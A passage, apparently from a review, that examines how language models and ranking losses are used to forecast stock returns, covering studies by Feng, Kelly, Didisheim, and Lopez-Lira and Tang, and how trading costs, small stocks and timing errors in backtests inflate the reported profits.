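| Method 2 | +20 | +30 | −40 | 200 | 10 |

Method 2 has the smaller error, but it puts B first and earns a third as much.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

Write rᵢ for the actual return of stock i and sᵢ for its forecast. A pointwise loss scores each stock on its own, as squared error does:

L = Σᵢ (sᵢ − rᵢ)²

In the example this is 800 for Method 1 and 600 for Method 2, so training would favor Method 2.

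A pairwise loss compares stocks two at a time. Feng and colleagues use

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, −(sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ))

When the forecasts put two stocks in the right order, the two differences have the same sign, so their product is positive and the pair adds nothing to the loss. Method 2 forecasts B 10 points above A, but A beat B by 20 points, so that pair adds 10 × 20 = 200. Its other two pairs are in the right order. The double sum counts every pair twice, so the total loss is 400. Method 1 puts all three pairs in the right order, so its loss is zero.

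Feng and colleagues train on the pointwise loss plus α times the pairwise loss. Method 1's combined loss is 800 and Method 2's is 600 + 400α, so Method 1, the better stock picker, has the lower loss only if α is above 0.5. They tried 0.1, 1 and 10 and chose among them using the validation period.

But their pairwise loss can fall without the ranking improving. It is zero if every stock gets the same forecast, because all the differences are zero, and halving all the forecasts halves it without changing the order. Squared error already shrinks forecasts, as Wan and colleagues found, and this term shrinks them further. A common alternative adds log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) to the loss for every pair in which stock i did better, where s is the forecast. A tie then adds 0.69, and the amount falls as the better stock's forecast rises above the other's.

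A listwise loss scores the whole list at once. One version converts the returns and the forecasts into shares that add up to one, then compares the shares:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) and qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Dividing the example's numbers by 10 keeps the exponentials manageable and makes A's actual share 88% and B's 12%. Method 1 gives A more than 99% and has a loss of 0.72. Method 2 gives A only 27% and has a loss of 1.20. The exponentials put nearly all the weight on the top of the list, which suits an investor who only buys. A long-short portfolio also needs the bottom to be right, and a correlation gives both ends equal weight. Wan and colleagues used a listwise objective in this sense when they trained a network to maximize the IC.

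### A ranking loss tested on past prices

Feng and colleagues' system uses each stock's closing price, its moving averages over 5 to 30 days, and known relations between companies, such as a shared industry or a supplier-customer link. It doesn't use news. A recurrent network turns each stock's price history into an embedding. A second component adjusts that embedding using the embeddings of related companies, with weights that can change from day to day.

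The data cover 1,026 stocks on the NASDAQ exchange and 1,737 on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Training used data from 2013 to 2015, validation used data from 2016, and the test ran from January 3 to December 8, 2017. Each day a simulated trader bought the top-ranked stock at the close and sold it at the next close. The reported return is the sum of these daily returns.

On NASDAQ, a plain recurrent network returned an average of 13% over five training runs when trained on squared error and 68% when trained on the combined loss. The standard deviation across runs was about 60 points, which is larger than the gap between the two averages. On the NYSE the figures were −90% and 56%, but this gap isn't decisive because an older price network trained on squared error returned 49%. The network that lost 90% used the settings that performed best in validation, and other settings would have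 returned 10% to 20%.

Adding the company relations raised the best returns to 119% on NASDAQ and 106% on the NYSE, while the S&P 500 gained 17%. The return on a one-stock portfolio depends heavily on a few days. Feng and colleagues report jumps in the NYSE results on two days when the exchange's best stock rose by more than 60%. Holding the best stock on both days would add over 120 percentage points, more than the gain for the whole period. When the trader held the top ten stocks, the returns fell to 27% on NASDAQ and 26% on the NYSE.

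Feng and colleagues ignore trading costs because brokers' fees are low. But replacing all ten stocks every day at 10 basis points per side costs 47% of capital over 237 days, so even the ten-stock portfolios would have lost money.

The test also has leakage, because Feng and colleagues divided each price by the stock's highest price from 2013 to 2017, so an input from early 2017 depends on prices from later that year. A stock far below its maximum had either already fallen from it or would later rise to it. The headline averages of 98% on the NYSE and 71% on NASDAQ also seem to come from two different versions of the system, each the better one for its exchange. The ranking loss is sensible, but this test is weak evidence that it makes money.

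### From a language model's vectors to a portfolio

The best-known method for ranking stocks by their news trains a model with an ordinary pointwise loss and ranks the stocks in a later step. Kelly, Xiu and Chen (2024) describe it in *Expected Returns and Large Language Models*, a set of slides for a paper that the *Review of Financial Studies* has since published. They compare prompting, which means asking a model a question about the text, to fishing with a rod, and using the model's embedding of the text to fishing with a net. Asking whether a headline is good news returns only that answer, whereas the embedding holds whatever the model has extracted from the article.

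A language model splits an article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. Averaging these vectors gives an embedding x for the article, often with thousands of numbers. A ridge regression then finds the coefficients b that minimize

Σ (R − xᵀb)² + λ‖b‖²,

where R is the stock's return on the next day and the sum runs over all the training examples. Without the second term, a regression with thousands of coefficients would fit the noise in the returns. The penalty λ pulls the coefficients toward zero. With a single input, it multiplies the ordinary coefficient by Σx² / (Σx² + λ), so a λ nine times as large as Σx² leaves a tenth of it.

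For a new article, xᵀb is the forecast. The program sorts the stocks by forecast and forms a long-short portfolio from the two ends of the list. The method does not train the language model itself on returns, so it takes little compute to run and to repeat with other models.

The study used Thomson Reuters articles about single companies. Sophia Zhengzi Li (2024), in *Discussion*, her comments on the study, says it covered 16 stock markets and 13 languages. Tan, in *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China*, says it covered 16 markets besides the United States. The models included BERT, RoBERTa, two generations of Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They predicted returns better than methods that count words or use older word embeddings. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and a combination of many models did best.

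The program used 24 hours of news, ending at 9 a.m., to predict returns over the next 24 hours. Li puts the annual Sharpe ratio at around 1.5 after costs of 10 basis points a day for large stocks and 20 for small ones. That would be good for a real fund, but Li raises several doubts. If the gain comes in the first minutes after 9 a.m., before New York's main session opens, few traders could have captured it. The returns were also much lower for large firms, whose prices react faster.

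Li also suggests a simple benchmark. Jiang, Li and Wang (2021) added up a stock's price moves in the 15-minute and overnight intervals in which news about it appeared, and used the sum to predict its return over the next five days. This uses the market's first reaction in place of a language model's reading of the text. From 2000 to 2019 the strategy earned 34% a year with equal amounts in each stock and 25% with weights proportional to company size. Li is recommending her own work, but the comparison is fair, because a language model adds little if the first price reaction predicts later returns just as well.

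Researchers can also train the language model itself on returns, which is called fine-tuning. Guo and Hauptmann (2024), of the asset manager RAM Active Investments, did this in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Stock Return Prediction Using Newsflow*. Their forecasts produced better portfolios than conventional sentiment scores. In a large set of stocks, models built to generate text did better than one built only to read it, but in small sets no model was consistently best.

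### How a tiny IC becomes a large Sharpe ratio

The number of stocks matters because of an approximation that investors use to judge forecasts:

Sharpe ratio ≈ IC × √N,

where N is the number of independent bets in a year. To see where it comes from, measure forecasts and returns in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that a trader sizes each position in proportion to its forecast. The average profit on one position is then the correlation between forecast and return, which is the IC, and the standard deviation of that profit is about 1. Over N independent positions the expected profit grows to N × IC, but the standard deviation grows only to √N. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula.

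Trading 500 stocks on each of 252 days makes 126,000 bets a year. An IC of 0.01 corresponds to a hit rate of 50.3%, barely better than chance. Yet multiplying that IC by the square root of the number of bets, about 355, gives a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5.

The weak point is the assumption that the bets are independent. If a model ranks thirty oil companies highly on the same morning, buying them all is closer to one bet than to thirty. If the profits on any two of the day's N positions have a correlation of ρ, the positions are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

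| Correlation between the profits of two positions | Independent bets a day, from 500 positions | Annual Sharpe ratio at an IC of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.7 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between two stocks, but it removes four fifths of the Sharpe ratio. At that correlation, any number of positions is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or 20, independent ones. Holding a position for a month has a similar effect over time, because the 21 days share the same stock and the same news and so don't count as 21 independent bets.

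The formula also leaves out trading costs, so a high Sharpe ratio can be very misleading. Spreading money over more stocks reduces risk but doesn't raise the average return per dollar. If a typical stock moves 2% a day, a strategy with an IC of 0.01 earns about 2.5 basis points a day per dollar of positions. A trader who opens and closes every position daily trades two dollars for each dollar held, so the strategy breaks even at a cost of only 1.25 basis points per dollar traded. At a cost of 10 basis points, the portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 3.5 loses money almost every day.

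### Removing the part of the news that company data predict

*The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest Sharpe ratios in this literature. It starts from the premise that much of what an article contains isn't new, because anyone with the company's financial data could have guessed it. For example, an article about a technology firm will probably mention software, and one about a company with heavy debts will probably mention credit ratings.

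They began with 11.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. Keeping only those about a single US stock and removing near-duplicates and very short or long texts left 6.7 million. They used the language model Mistral to turn each article into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, again by averaging over tokens, then averaged the embeddings of each stock's articles for each month. In a typical month, about half of the roughly 4,200 stocks had any news.

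Each month they regress the embeddings on 132 characteristics of the stocks, such as size, debt, profitability and past returns:

E = Sβ + ε

E holds the embeddings, S holds the characteristics, and the remainder, ε, is called "pure news." The characteristics explain only about 8% of the variation in the embeddings, so most of it remains in ε.

The next step skips the forecast. The weight of a stock in the portfolio is εᵢᵀb, a weighted sum of its 4,096 pure news numbers, and the program chooses b to minimize

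Σₜ (1 − Pₜ)² + λ‖b‖²,

where Pₜ is the portfolio's return in month t. The first term is smallest when the portfolio earns the same positive amount every month, which favors steady returns over volatile ones. (The target of 1 only sets the scale.) The weights for each month come from earlier months, after a first training period of two years. Trading takes place at the end of the month, when the average article is already about two weeks old, so the overnight reaction to the news can't explain the results.

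| Portfolio | Annual Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 1.1 |
| Raw embeddings minus each month's average | 1.7 |
| Pure news | 3.1 |
| Pure news, stocks above the NYSE median size | 1.4 |
| Pure news, smaller stocks | 2.7 |
| Best portfolio built on one of the 132 characteristics | 1.4 |

Removing 8% of the variation nearly triples the Sharpe ratio because it reduces risk. Per dollar of positions, the average return slipped from 5.3% to 4.8% a year, but volatility fell by 70%. The raw portfolio was concentrated in a few large bets on well-known patterns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. Effective rank, which estimates how many separate sources of movement a set of portfolios has, rose from 15 to 130. The square root of 130/15 is 2.9, close to the 2.8-fold rise in the Sharpe ratio. The square-root formula would lead one to expect this, though the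 match is partly luck because effective rank doesn't literally count bets.

So the "pure news" step makes the portfolio safer but no more profitable per dollar, and the return per dollar has to cover trading costs. Didisheim and colleagues assume a cost of 10 basis points per dollar traded. They report monthly turnover of 75%, but their definition counts only half of all trades, so the portfolio trades 1.5 dollars a month, or 18 a year, for each dollar of positions. Trading costs would therefore reduce the 4.8% annual return by 1.8 percentage points and cut the Sharpe ratio to about 1.9. At 20 basis points the ratio would be about 0.8, and at 27 trading costs would use up the entire return. A uniform 10 basis points is optimistic for a portfolio that includes many small companies; the earlier study by Chen, Kelly and Xiu assumed 20 for small stocks.

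Averaging the signal over six months of news instead of one reduces turnover and keeps the Sharpe ratio before costs near 3. The result after costs is better than that of any of the 132 characteristics. Slower trading works because the effect lasts. Waiting an extra month before trading halves the return, but some of it remains for about a year and a half. The event-tuple portfolio of Li, Qiao and Zheng, by contrast, lost its whole return after a one-day delay.

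To find out what the portfolio trades on, Didisheim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that single entries tend to match recognizable topics. Prices kept moving in the same direction after news that was negative in tone or full of figures, such as food recalls or earnings guidance. They tended to reverse after ambiguous news and after heavily covered topics, such as the bank bailouts of 2008. The pattern fits the idea that traders are slow to react to bad news and dense numbers, but it is weak, since the four text properties the study measured explain about 4% of the differences between topics.

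Kelly is head of machine learning at AQR Capital Management, a fund manager that trades on statistical models. The paper discloses this and adds that AQR may or may not use similar methods. Kelly had been experimenting with language models for investing since 2017, according to Institutional Investor's *AQR Experiments With GPT to Improve Returns*. Working at AQR probably gives Kelly some knowledge of real trading costs, and it doesn't make the results wrong. But a fund manager gains from a reputation for finding such signals, so a replication by people without that interest would be very valuable.

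### Small stocks, and choices made after seeing the data

In a more conventional test, Didisheim and colleagues forecast returns from pure news with a ridge regression, sorted the stocks into fifths each month, and measured each fifth's average return above the risk-free rate.

| Fifth of stocks, by forecast | Equal amounts in each stock | Weights by company size, with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.5% | 5.9% |
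| Second | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Third | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| Fourth | 11.6% | 10.4% |
| Highest | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| Highest minus lowest | 12.8% | 6.7% |
| Sharpe ratio of the difference | 2.7 | 1.25 |

A table like this is good evidence that forecasts order stocks correctly on average. Returns rise at every step, so the result doesn't depend on a few extreme stocks, as it did with Feng and colleagues' single pick. Sorting also doesn't require assuming how much returns should rise with the forecast.

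The two columns differ because the first gives a tiny company the same weight as Apple. Didisheim and colleagues argue that the Sharpe ratio is lower for large stocks because there are fewer of them, about 830 in a typical month, and that small stocks are not really priced worse. When they drew random samples of 832 stocks of all sizes, the Sharpe ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.5, close to the 1.4 for large stocks.

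Holding fewer stocks should raise risk without lowering the average return. In the table, however, giving larger companies more weight cuts the average return nearly in half, from 12.8% to 6.7%, while volatility hardly changes. The simplest explanation is that news predicts the returns of large companies less well. If the size-weighted version trades as heavily as the main portfolio, a trading cost of 10 basis points would reduce its 6.7% return by 3.6 percentage points. The Sharpe ratios of the random samples don't follow the square-root formula either. For 300 stocks instead of 2,500, the formula predicts a ratio of about 1.1, but the actual figure was 0.5. Re-estimating the weights b on each sample also meant that smaller samples gave the program less data to learn from.

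Returns can depend far more heavily on small stocks. StockGPT, a model that forecasts from past returns without any news, earned 119% a year before costs from 2001 to 2023 when stocks were weighted equally and 27% when they were weighted by company size, according to CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*. Waiting one day before trading cut the equal-weighted return to 26%. An investor who put a large sum into the equal-weighted portfolio would have moved the prices of the smallest stocks and earned far less than 119%.

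Every sort also involves choices, such as how many groups to form, how to weight the stocks, which ones to leave out and how long to hold them. Researchers who try many combinations and report the best will find strategies that look profitable by chance. Among 20 worthless strategies tested over one year, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. Over 25 years, the expected best of a thousand is only about 0.65. Selecting the best result could therefore explain much of the performance reported in short tests, but it can't explain a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 over a period as long as the pure news test.

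Didisheim and colleagues also reported results for other news sources and language models. Using articles from Dow Jones instead of Reuters gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.7. Embeddings from other language models gave between 1.5 and 4.1, with larger models doing better, and a small point-in-time model gave 1.6. The five-year Sharpe ratio fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 by the end of 2022. All these tests use the same quarter century of US returns and the same method of matching articles to stocks, so an error in that shared data could inflate them all.

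## Language models tested on headlines published after their training

A chatbot can assess a headline without the past returns that a regression on embeddings needs to learn which news raises prices. Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 assess 159,137 headline observations on 4,123 US companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. A headline about two companies counts as two observations. The training text of their GPT-4 version ends in September 2021, so it should contain nothing about how these stories turned out. Mainly for this reason, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) counts the study among the strongest recent evidence that language models can find profitable trades.

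### The question and the headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang prompt GPT-4 to act as a financial expert who recommends stocks and to judge whether a headline is good or bad for a company's share price in the short term. GPT-4 outputs YES for good news, NO for bad news, or UNKNOWN, followed by a one-sentence explanation. They score these answers as 1, −1 and 0. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero to make the results reproducible.

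They kept only headlines that are mainly about the company in question, and dropped repeated news and headlines that just report a price move. Two thirds of the remaining headlines come from press releases, which companies write themselves, so the positive average score (0.31) is unsurprising. About 82% of the headlines are overnight news (after 4 p.m. or before 9 a.m.), and the rest are intraday news.

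### Why 93% of days is not 93% of headlines

The long-short portfolio gained from the first, untradable reaction to overnight news on 93.3% of days, and from the first reaction to intraday news on 88.8%. The intraday figure is flawed because its window runs from the previous day's close to 15 minutes after the headline. For a 2 p.m. headline, that includes the whole morning's price moves, some of which may have prompted the story.

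GPT-4's accuracy on single headlines is much lower than 93%. On an average day the overnight portfolio holds 69 stocks long and 20 short, with a dollar in each leg. If every stock moved 1% up or down, independently of the others, and GPT-4 got 60% of the directions right, each leg would have an expected gain of 0.2%, or 0.4% for the two together. The standard deviation of the daily total would be about 0.25%, so the portfolio would lose money only when its result was more than 1.6 standard deviations below average. That would happen on about 5% of days, even with GPT-4 wrong about 40% of the stocks.

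Lopez-Lira and Tang don't report accuracy per headline, but their regressions allow a rough estimate. GPT-4's scores, together with the average return of each company and each date, explain 8.4% of the variation in the first reaction to overnight news. Even if the scores alone explained all 8.4%, their correlation with the reaction would be about 0.29, which corresponds to a hit rate of 59% for normally distributed variables.

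The portfolio's hit rate on the later drift is 58% for overnight news and 55% for intraday news. In slides from September 2024, Lopez-Lira and Tang report that the scores explain about 0.1% of the variation in next-day returns. That implies a correlation of about 0.03 and a hit rate of 51% per headline.

### Where prices kept moving

The overnight portfolio, which holds positions from the open to the close, earned 34 basis points a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The intraday portfolio, which trades at the close on the day of the headline and holds until the next close, earned 50 basis points with a Sharpe ratio of 2.63. The overnight portfolio's average return is nearly five standard errors above zero, which is hard to attribute to luck. Holding its positions for another day would have added 19 basis points, and after that the returns were no longer significant.

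Nearly all the drift came from smaller companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang split the stocks into thirds by company size and formed a portfolio from each.

| Companies | Long-short return per day, before costs | Sharpe ratio | Average move after the open, good news | Average move after the open, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 0.73% | 3.09 | +0.06% | −0.70% |
| Middle third | 0.28% | 2.09 | +0.11% | −0.18% |
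| Largest third | 0.00% | 0.06 | +0.05% | +0.06% |

Among the largest companies, the portfolio still had the first reaction right on 84% of days, but the drift was zero. This is consistent with the S&P 500 test by Dehkordi and colleagues, which showed no link with the move after the open. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested trading agents built on five language models on 56 large US stocks. The agents bought or sold before earnings announcements and after falls on bad news, and none of them beat simple rules such as buying every time.

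The drift also occurs outside the smallest companies. When Lopez-Lira and Tang removed shares priced at $5 or less and companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, the portfolio still earned 25 basis points a day.

The stocks that the full portfolio sold short fell by 26 basis points a day, but stocks with neutral headlines also fell, by 20. Much of the gain from selling short therefore had little to do with GPT-4's ability to tell bad news from neutral news. When small stocks were excluded, stocks with neutral headlines instead gained 7 basis points a day, while those with bad headlines lost 13.

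The results also varied by topic. After headlines about earnings and revenue, prices moved an average of 337 basis points in GPT-4's direction by the open, then 5 the other way. Prices followed a similar pattern after news of clinical trials. After headlines about share purchases and sales by company insiders, they moved 71 basis points in the predicted direction by the open and another 26 afterward. For dividend announcements, the moves were 46 and 22 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that traders price earnings news at once and underreact to less prominent news. This is plausible, since many professionals wait for earnings reports, but a test that ends the same afternoon can't detect the slower drift that Bernard and Thomas found after earnings announcements.

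Across the 81,700 headlines that GPT-4 called good or bad, the average drift was 9.3 basis points, less than the 10-basis-point cost of a round-trip trade. The portfolio did better because it put half its money into the minority of stocks with bad news.

GPT-4 also made systematic mistakes. According to the 2024 slides, it tended to rate new convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) as good news, and its calls on them did about half a percentage point worse than those on a typical headline. Its calls on reverse stock splits did about 4.5 points better, though only about 200 headlines covered them.

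### Does the model have to be large?

In the study's theory, a language model's readings of the news can predict returns only if the model is sophisticated enough. The required level is higher where more traders already read the news well. Lopez-Lira and Tang tested this by scoring the same overnight headlines with 12 models.

| Model | Parameters | Days with the first reaction right | Sharpe ratio of the drift, all stocks | Sharpe ratio of the drift, without small stocks |
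|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 93% | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 93% | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| Llama 2, large | 70 billion | 86% | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| Llama 2, medium | 13 billion | 86% | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| Llama 2, small | 7 billion | 66% | −0.43 | 0.45 |
| BART-Large | 400 million | 86% | 1.05 | 3.32 |
| DistilBart | under 400 million | 87% | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 55% | −0.11 | 0.20 |

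The three Llama models give the best comparison of model size because they share a design and training data, and the larger ones did better. Their training text runs to September 2022, so almost the first year of the test falls before their cutoff, but that applies to all three equally.

The results in the last column are evidence against the threshold. Without small stocks, BART-Large and its compressed version, DistilBart, both had higher Sharpe ratios than GPT-4, though they have a tiny fraction of the parameters of even the large Llama model. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that the ranking of models is very similar with and without small stocks, but the ranking for the drift clearly changes.

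Part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also comes from diversification. GPT-3.5 labeled so few headlines bad that its portfolio had only six short positions on an average day, which made its returns volatile. The portfolio earned 29 basis points a day, which at GPT-4's volatility would have given a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 instead of 1.66. GPT-1 and GPT-2 can't follow instructions, so Lopez-Lira and Tang used a cruder test in which the models completed a sentence about the share price and the researchers counted words such as "soar" and "plummet" in the result. Some of the two models' failures may come from that method.

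Lopez-Lira and Tang also compared GPT-4 with logistic regressions on headline embeddings, refitted each month to the previous six months of headlines and returns. The embeddings came from OpenAI and from MiniLM, a small open model. For overnight news, the OpenAI embeddings produced a drift Sharpe ratio of 2.53 and a portfolio hit rate of 59.9%, slightly above GPT-4's 58.1%. MiniLM's Sharpe ratio was 1.42. For intraday news, which provided only a quarter as many training examples, the Sharpe ratios fell to 1.71 for the OpenAI embeddings and 0.79 for MiniLM, compared with 2.63 for GPT-4.

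GPT-4's advantage is thus largest where training data are scarce. However, the test put the embeddings at a disadvantage, because the training period was only six months and the fitting procedure stopped after at most ten steps. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the results a lower bound for both methods.

### Thirty-four basis points against the cost of trading

The portfolio buys a dollar of stock and shorts another dollar's worth at the open, then closes both positions by evening, so it makes two round trips a day. At 10 basis points per round trip, costs total 20 basis points a day, which cuts the daily return from 34 to 14. At 20 basis points per round trip, costs total 40 and the portfolio loses 6 basis points a day.

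Lopez-Lira and Tang report a gain of 14.6 basis points a day and a loss of 4.5. These differ slightly from figures that assume daily turnover of 200% of capital, because actual turnover is about 190%. A cost of 10 basis points per round trip therefore reduces the daily return by 19 basis points. The Sharpe ratio after that cost is 1.29.

To reduce costs, they also tried moving only a quarter of the way toward the target portfolio each day. Turnover fell to 46%, and the Sharpe ratio at a cost of 10 basis points rose slightly, to 1.34. But positions shrank from 196% of capital to 54%, and the return before costs fell to 8.5 basis points a day. The break-even cost per round trip rose only from 17.7 to 18.5 basis points, so slower trading saves very little per dollar invested.

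Company size affects the returns more. When larger companies were weighted more heavily, the portfolio earned 5.4 basis points a day before costs and lost 3.9 basis points a day after costs of just 5 basis points per round trip. An investor therefore has to trade small stocks, and sell many of them short, to earn the reported returns. The cost tests charge the same flat rate for every stock and add no fee for borrowing shares. Both assumptions make the strategy look more profitable than it would be, because its profits come mostly from small companies with bad news.

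### Falling returns and the adoption of language models

The overnight strategy's Sharpe ratio fell in every period of the test. The Sharpe ratios in the table below are from Lopez-Lira and Tang. The daily returns are estimates that assume a constant volatility of 1.8% a day.

| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio before costs | Estimated return per day, before costs | After 10 basis points per round trip |
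|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 74 basis points | 55 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 42 | 23 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 26 | 7 |
| January to May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | 14 | −5 |

The estimates fit the published averages well. They imply 38 basis points a day up to the end of 2023, which matches the figure in the 2024 slides, whose charts end at about that time. If the estimates are right, by early 2024 the strategy no longer earned enough to cover even the lower cost of 10 basis points.

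Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that traders' use of language models caused the decline. In the earlier example of a stock whose value falls from 100 to 95, the price opens at 96 because inattentive traders, with 20% of the weight, still value it at 100. If half of those traders start using a language model that reads news as well as the attentive traders do, and the weights stay the same, the stock opens at 95.5 and the drift is halved. If all of them do, it opens at 95 and there is no drift to profit from.

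The timing only partly fits. Monthly visits to ChatGPT grew from about 152 million in November 2022, when it launched, to more than 1.5 billion by the end of 2023, and the Sharpe ratio fell over the same period. But the ratio's largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came between late 2021 and 2022, before most investors had heard of ChatGPT. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022 and that asset managers' use of such tools rose sharply that year. They have no data on who traded on language models' output about the news, and they accept that changing market conditions could have contributed.

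The size of the decline is also very uncertain. A Sharpe ratio estimated from 64 days has a standard error of about 2, and one estimated from 105 days about 1.5. The fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is about twice the standard error of the difference, so some decline is likely.

Wider use of AI need not make prices more informative in every respect. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) shows in theory that as trading AI improves, prices can reveal less about new discoveries even as they become a better guide for investors who lack the means to study public records in depth. Smaller profits from public headlines are compatible with this result.

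Later evidence suggests that news still had some predictive value after 2024. In *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026), a monthly strategy built on Llama 2's embeddings had a Sharpe ratio of 2.57 over 2023 to 2025, all after the model's training cutoff. The test covers only 35 months, and the strategy trades far less often than the GPT-4 portfolio, so the result can't show whether the one-day drift persisted.

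### What a test after the cutoff leaves open

Testing on later headlines removes the most obvious objection, that the model's training data included what happened to the stock. Lopez-Lira and Tang used a fixed version of GPT-4 from March 14, 2023, and their test runs for another 14 months, so the model could not have been trained on text from that period even if OpenAI had added some after the stated cutoff. The strategy still made money before costs in those 14 months, although less than earlier.

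The researchers could see stock returns from after the model's training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and Tang posted the first version of their study in April 2023, when more than half of the eventual test period was over. They could have tried several prompts on those months and kept the best. Nothing suggests that they did, but only fixing the prompt in advance would rule it out. In their one check on wording, they asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before answering instead of after. The two prompts gave the same answer for 93.5% of 1,000 headlines.

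Other studies disagree about how much wording matters:

- *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) compared prompts that did and did not tell GPT that its scores would serve to predict returns. Before the cutoff, the prompt that revealed the goal earned 1.55% a month against 1.07%. After the cutoff the difference vanished, though both still predicted returns.
- *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found that adding instructions to correct a model's optimism largely eliminated the ability of its news classifications to predict returns.
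- *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) predicted the whole market instead of single stocks, and its results held up under alternative prompts.
- *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found no significant return from simple questions to chatbots, but 2.24% a month from structured prompts. That test lasted only ten months.

The first result is reassuring because it suggests that testing after the cutoff removes some of the advantage of a well-chosen prompt. The second shows that a reasonable-looking change can still destroy the result. The choice of model also matters. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models read headlines and found that their forecasts differed substantially by provider and investment horizon.

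The 670 trading days also cover only one market period, with rising interest rates and a sharp fall in share prices in 2022. Small stocks did badly in those years, which may have helped a strategy that earned most of its money by selling them short. Testing on headlines published after the training cutoff can't separate that effect from skill in reading the news. A longer test would require waiting for more data or using models whose training ended much earlier.

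## Errors of timing, sampling and labelling in the data

A backtest can use information from the future even if its language model contains none about the test period. The researcher must assign each article a time, a stock and a return, then divide the articles into training and test sets. A mistake in any of these steps can make the backtest show a profit that no trader could have earned.

### Headlines from after the close

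Suppose a company raises its profit forecast at 4:05 p.m. on a Tuesday (the prices are invented).

| New York time | What happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:00 p.m. | The market closes | 100.00 |
| Tuesday, 4:05 p.m. | The headline appears | |
| Wednesday, 9:30 a.m. | The market opens | 106.00 |
| Wednesday, 4:00 p.m. | The market closes | 105.50 |

Price data often come as one row per day, so the easiest way to combine them with news is to match the dates. The headline, published five minutes after Tuesday's close, then shares a row with that close. A backtest that buys at Tuesday's close of 100.00 gains 5.5% by Wednesday's close, but it trades on news that isn't out yet. A real trader buys at Wednesday's open and loses about 0.5% by the close. Some backtests instead match the headline with Tuesday's return, which was complete before the news came out.

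Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this error on 56 large US stocks from January to November 2026. The fixed trading rule was to buy a stock for one day after headlines about better-than-expected results or a raised company forecast, and to short it after headlines about disappointing results or a lowered forecast.

| Average return per trade | Matched by date, traded from close to close | Matched by publication time, traded from the next open |
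|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 32.0 basis points (444 trades) | −6.7 basis points (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines published after the close | 103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

If each of the 178 after-close headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the date-matched version lost an average of about 15 basis points. The after-close trades therefore account for more than the whole profit.

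The same error inflates an IC. When GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored the tone of headlines, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.050 with next-day returns when headlines were matched to returns by date, but only 0.021 when they were matched by publication time. The error affects earnings news most, because companies often release it in the evening. The market had already closed when 39% of the earnings headlines that reported new facts were published, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings.

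Most of the false profit comes from the entry price. Wang also gave trading agents the evening's headlines before they decided but still filled their orders at the next open, and the agents' returns did not measurably improve.

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one backtest rule at a time for models that forecast large US and Chinese stocks from past prices alone. Letting a model trade at the same closing price it used as input added less than 0.1 to the average Sharpe ratio of their more complex models. This shortcut is nearly harmless with prices, but is more serious with news matched by date, because the model also sees announcements made that evening, after the trade. Trading at the morning's open on data from the full day, including the closing price, raised the Sharpe ratio by about 12 in the United States and 16 in China. Matching a day's headlines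 with the return from that morning's open is the same kind of mistake.

The remedy is to use only what appeared before the decision and to enter at the first available price afterward. If the decision comes after the close of day t and the position lasts h days, Zhang and colleagues define the return to predict as

log(Oₜ₊ₕ₊₁ / Oₜ₊₁),

where O is the opening price. Some researchers leave a safety margin as well. In *The Price of Thought* (2026), the news window closes at 9:00 a.m., half an hour before the open. Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, move articles from the last 30 minutes of trading to the next session.

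*Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) moves articles published after 4:00 p.m. to the next trading day, which puts evening news on the right day. This cutoff isn't enough for intraday news if the return starts at the previous close, because the return then includes price moves from before the article appeared. Lopez-Lira and Tang's figure for the first reaction to intraday news has this problem.

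### Rounded and revised time stamps

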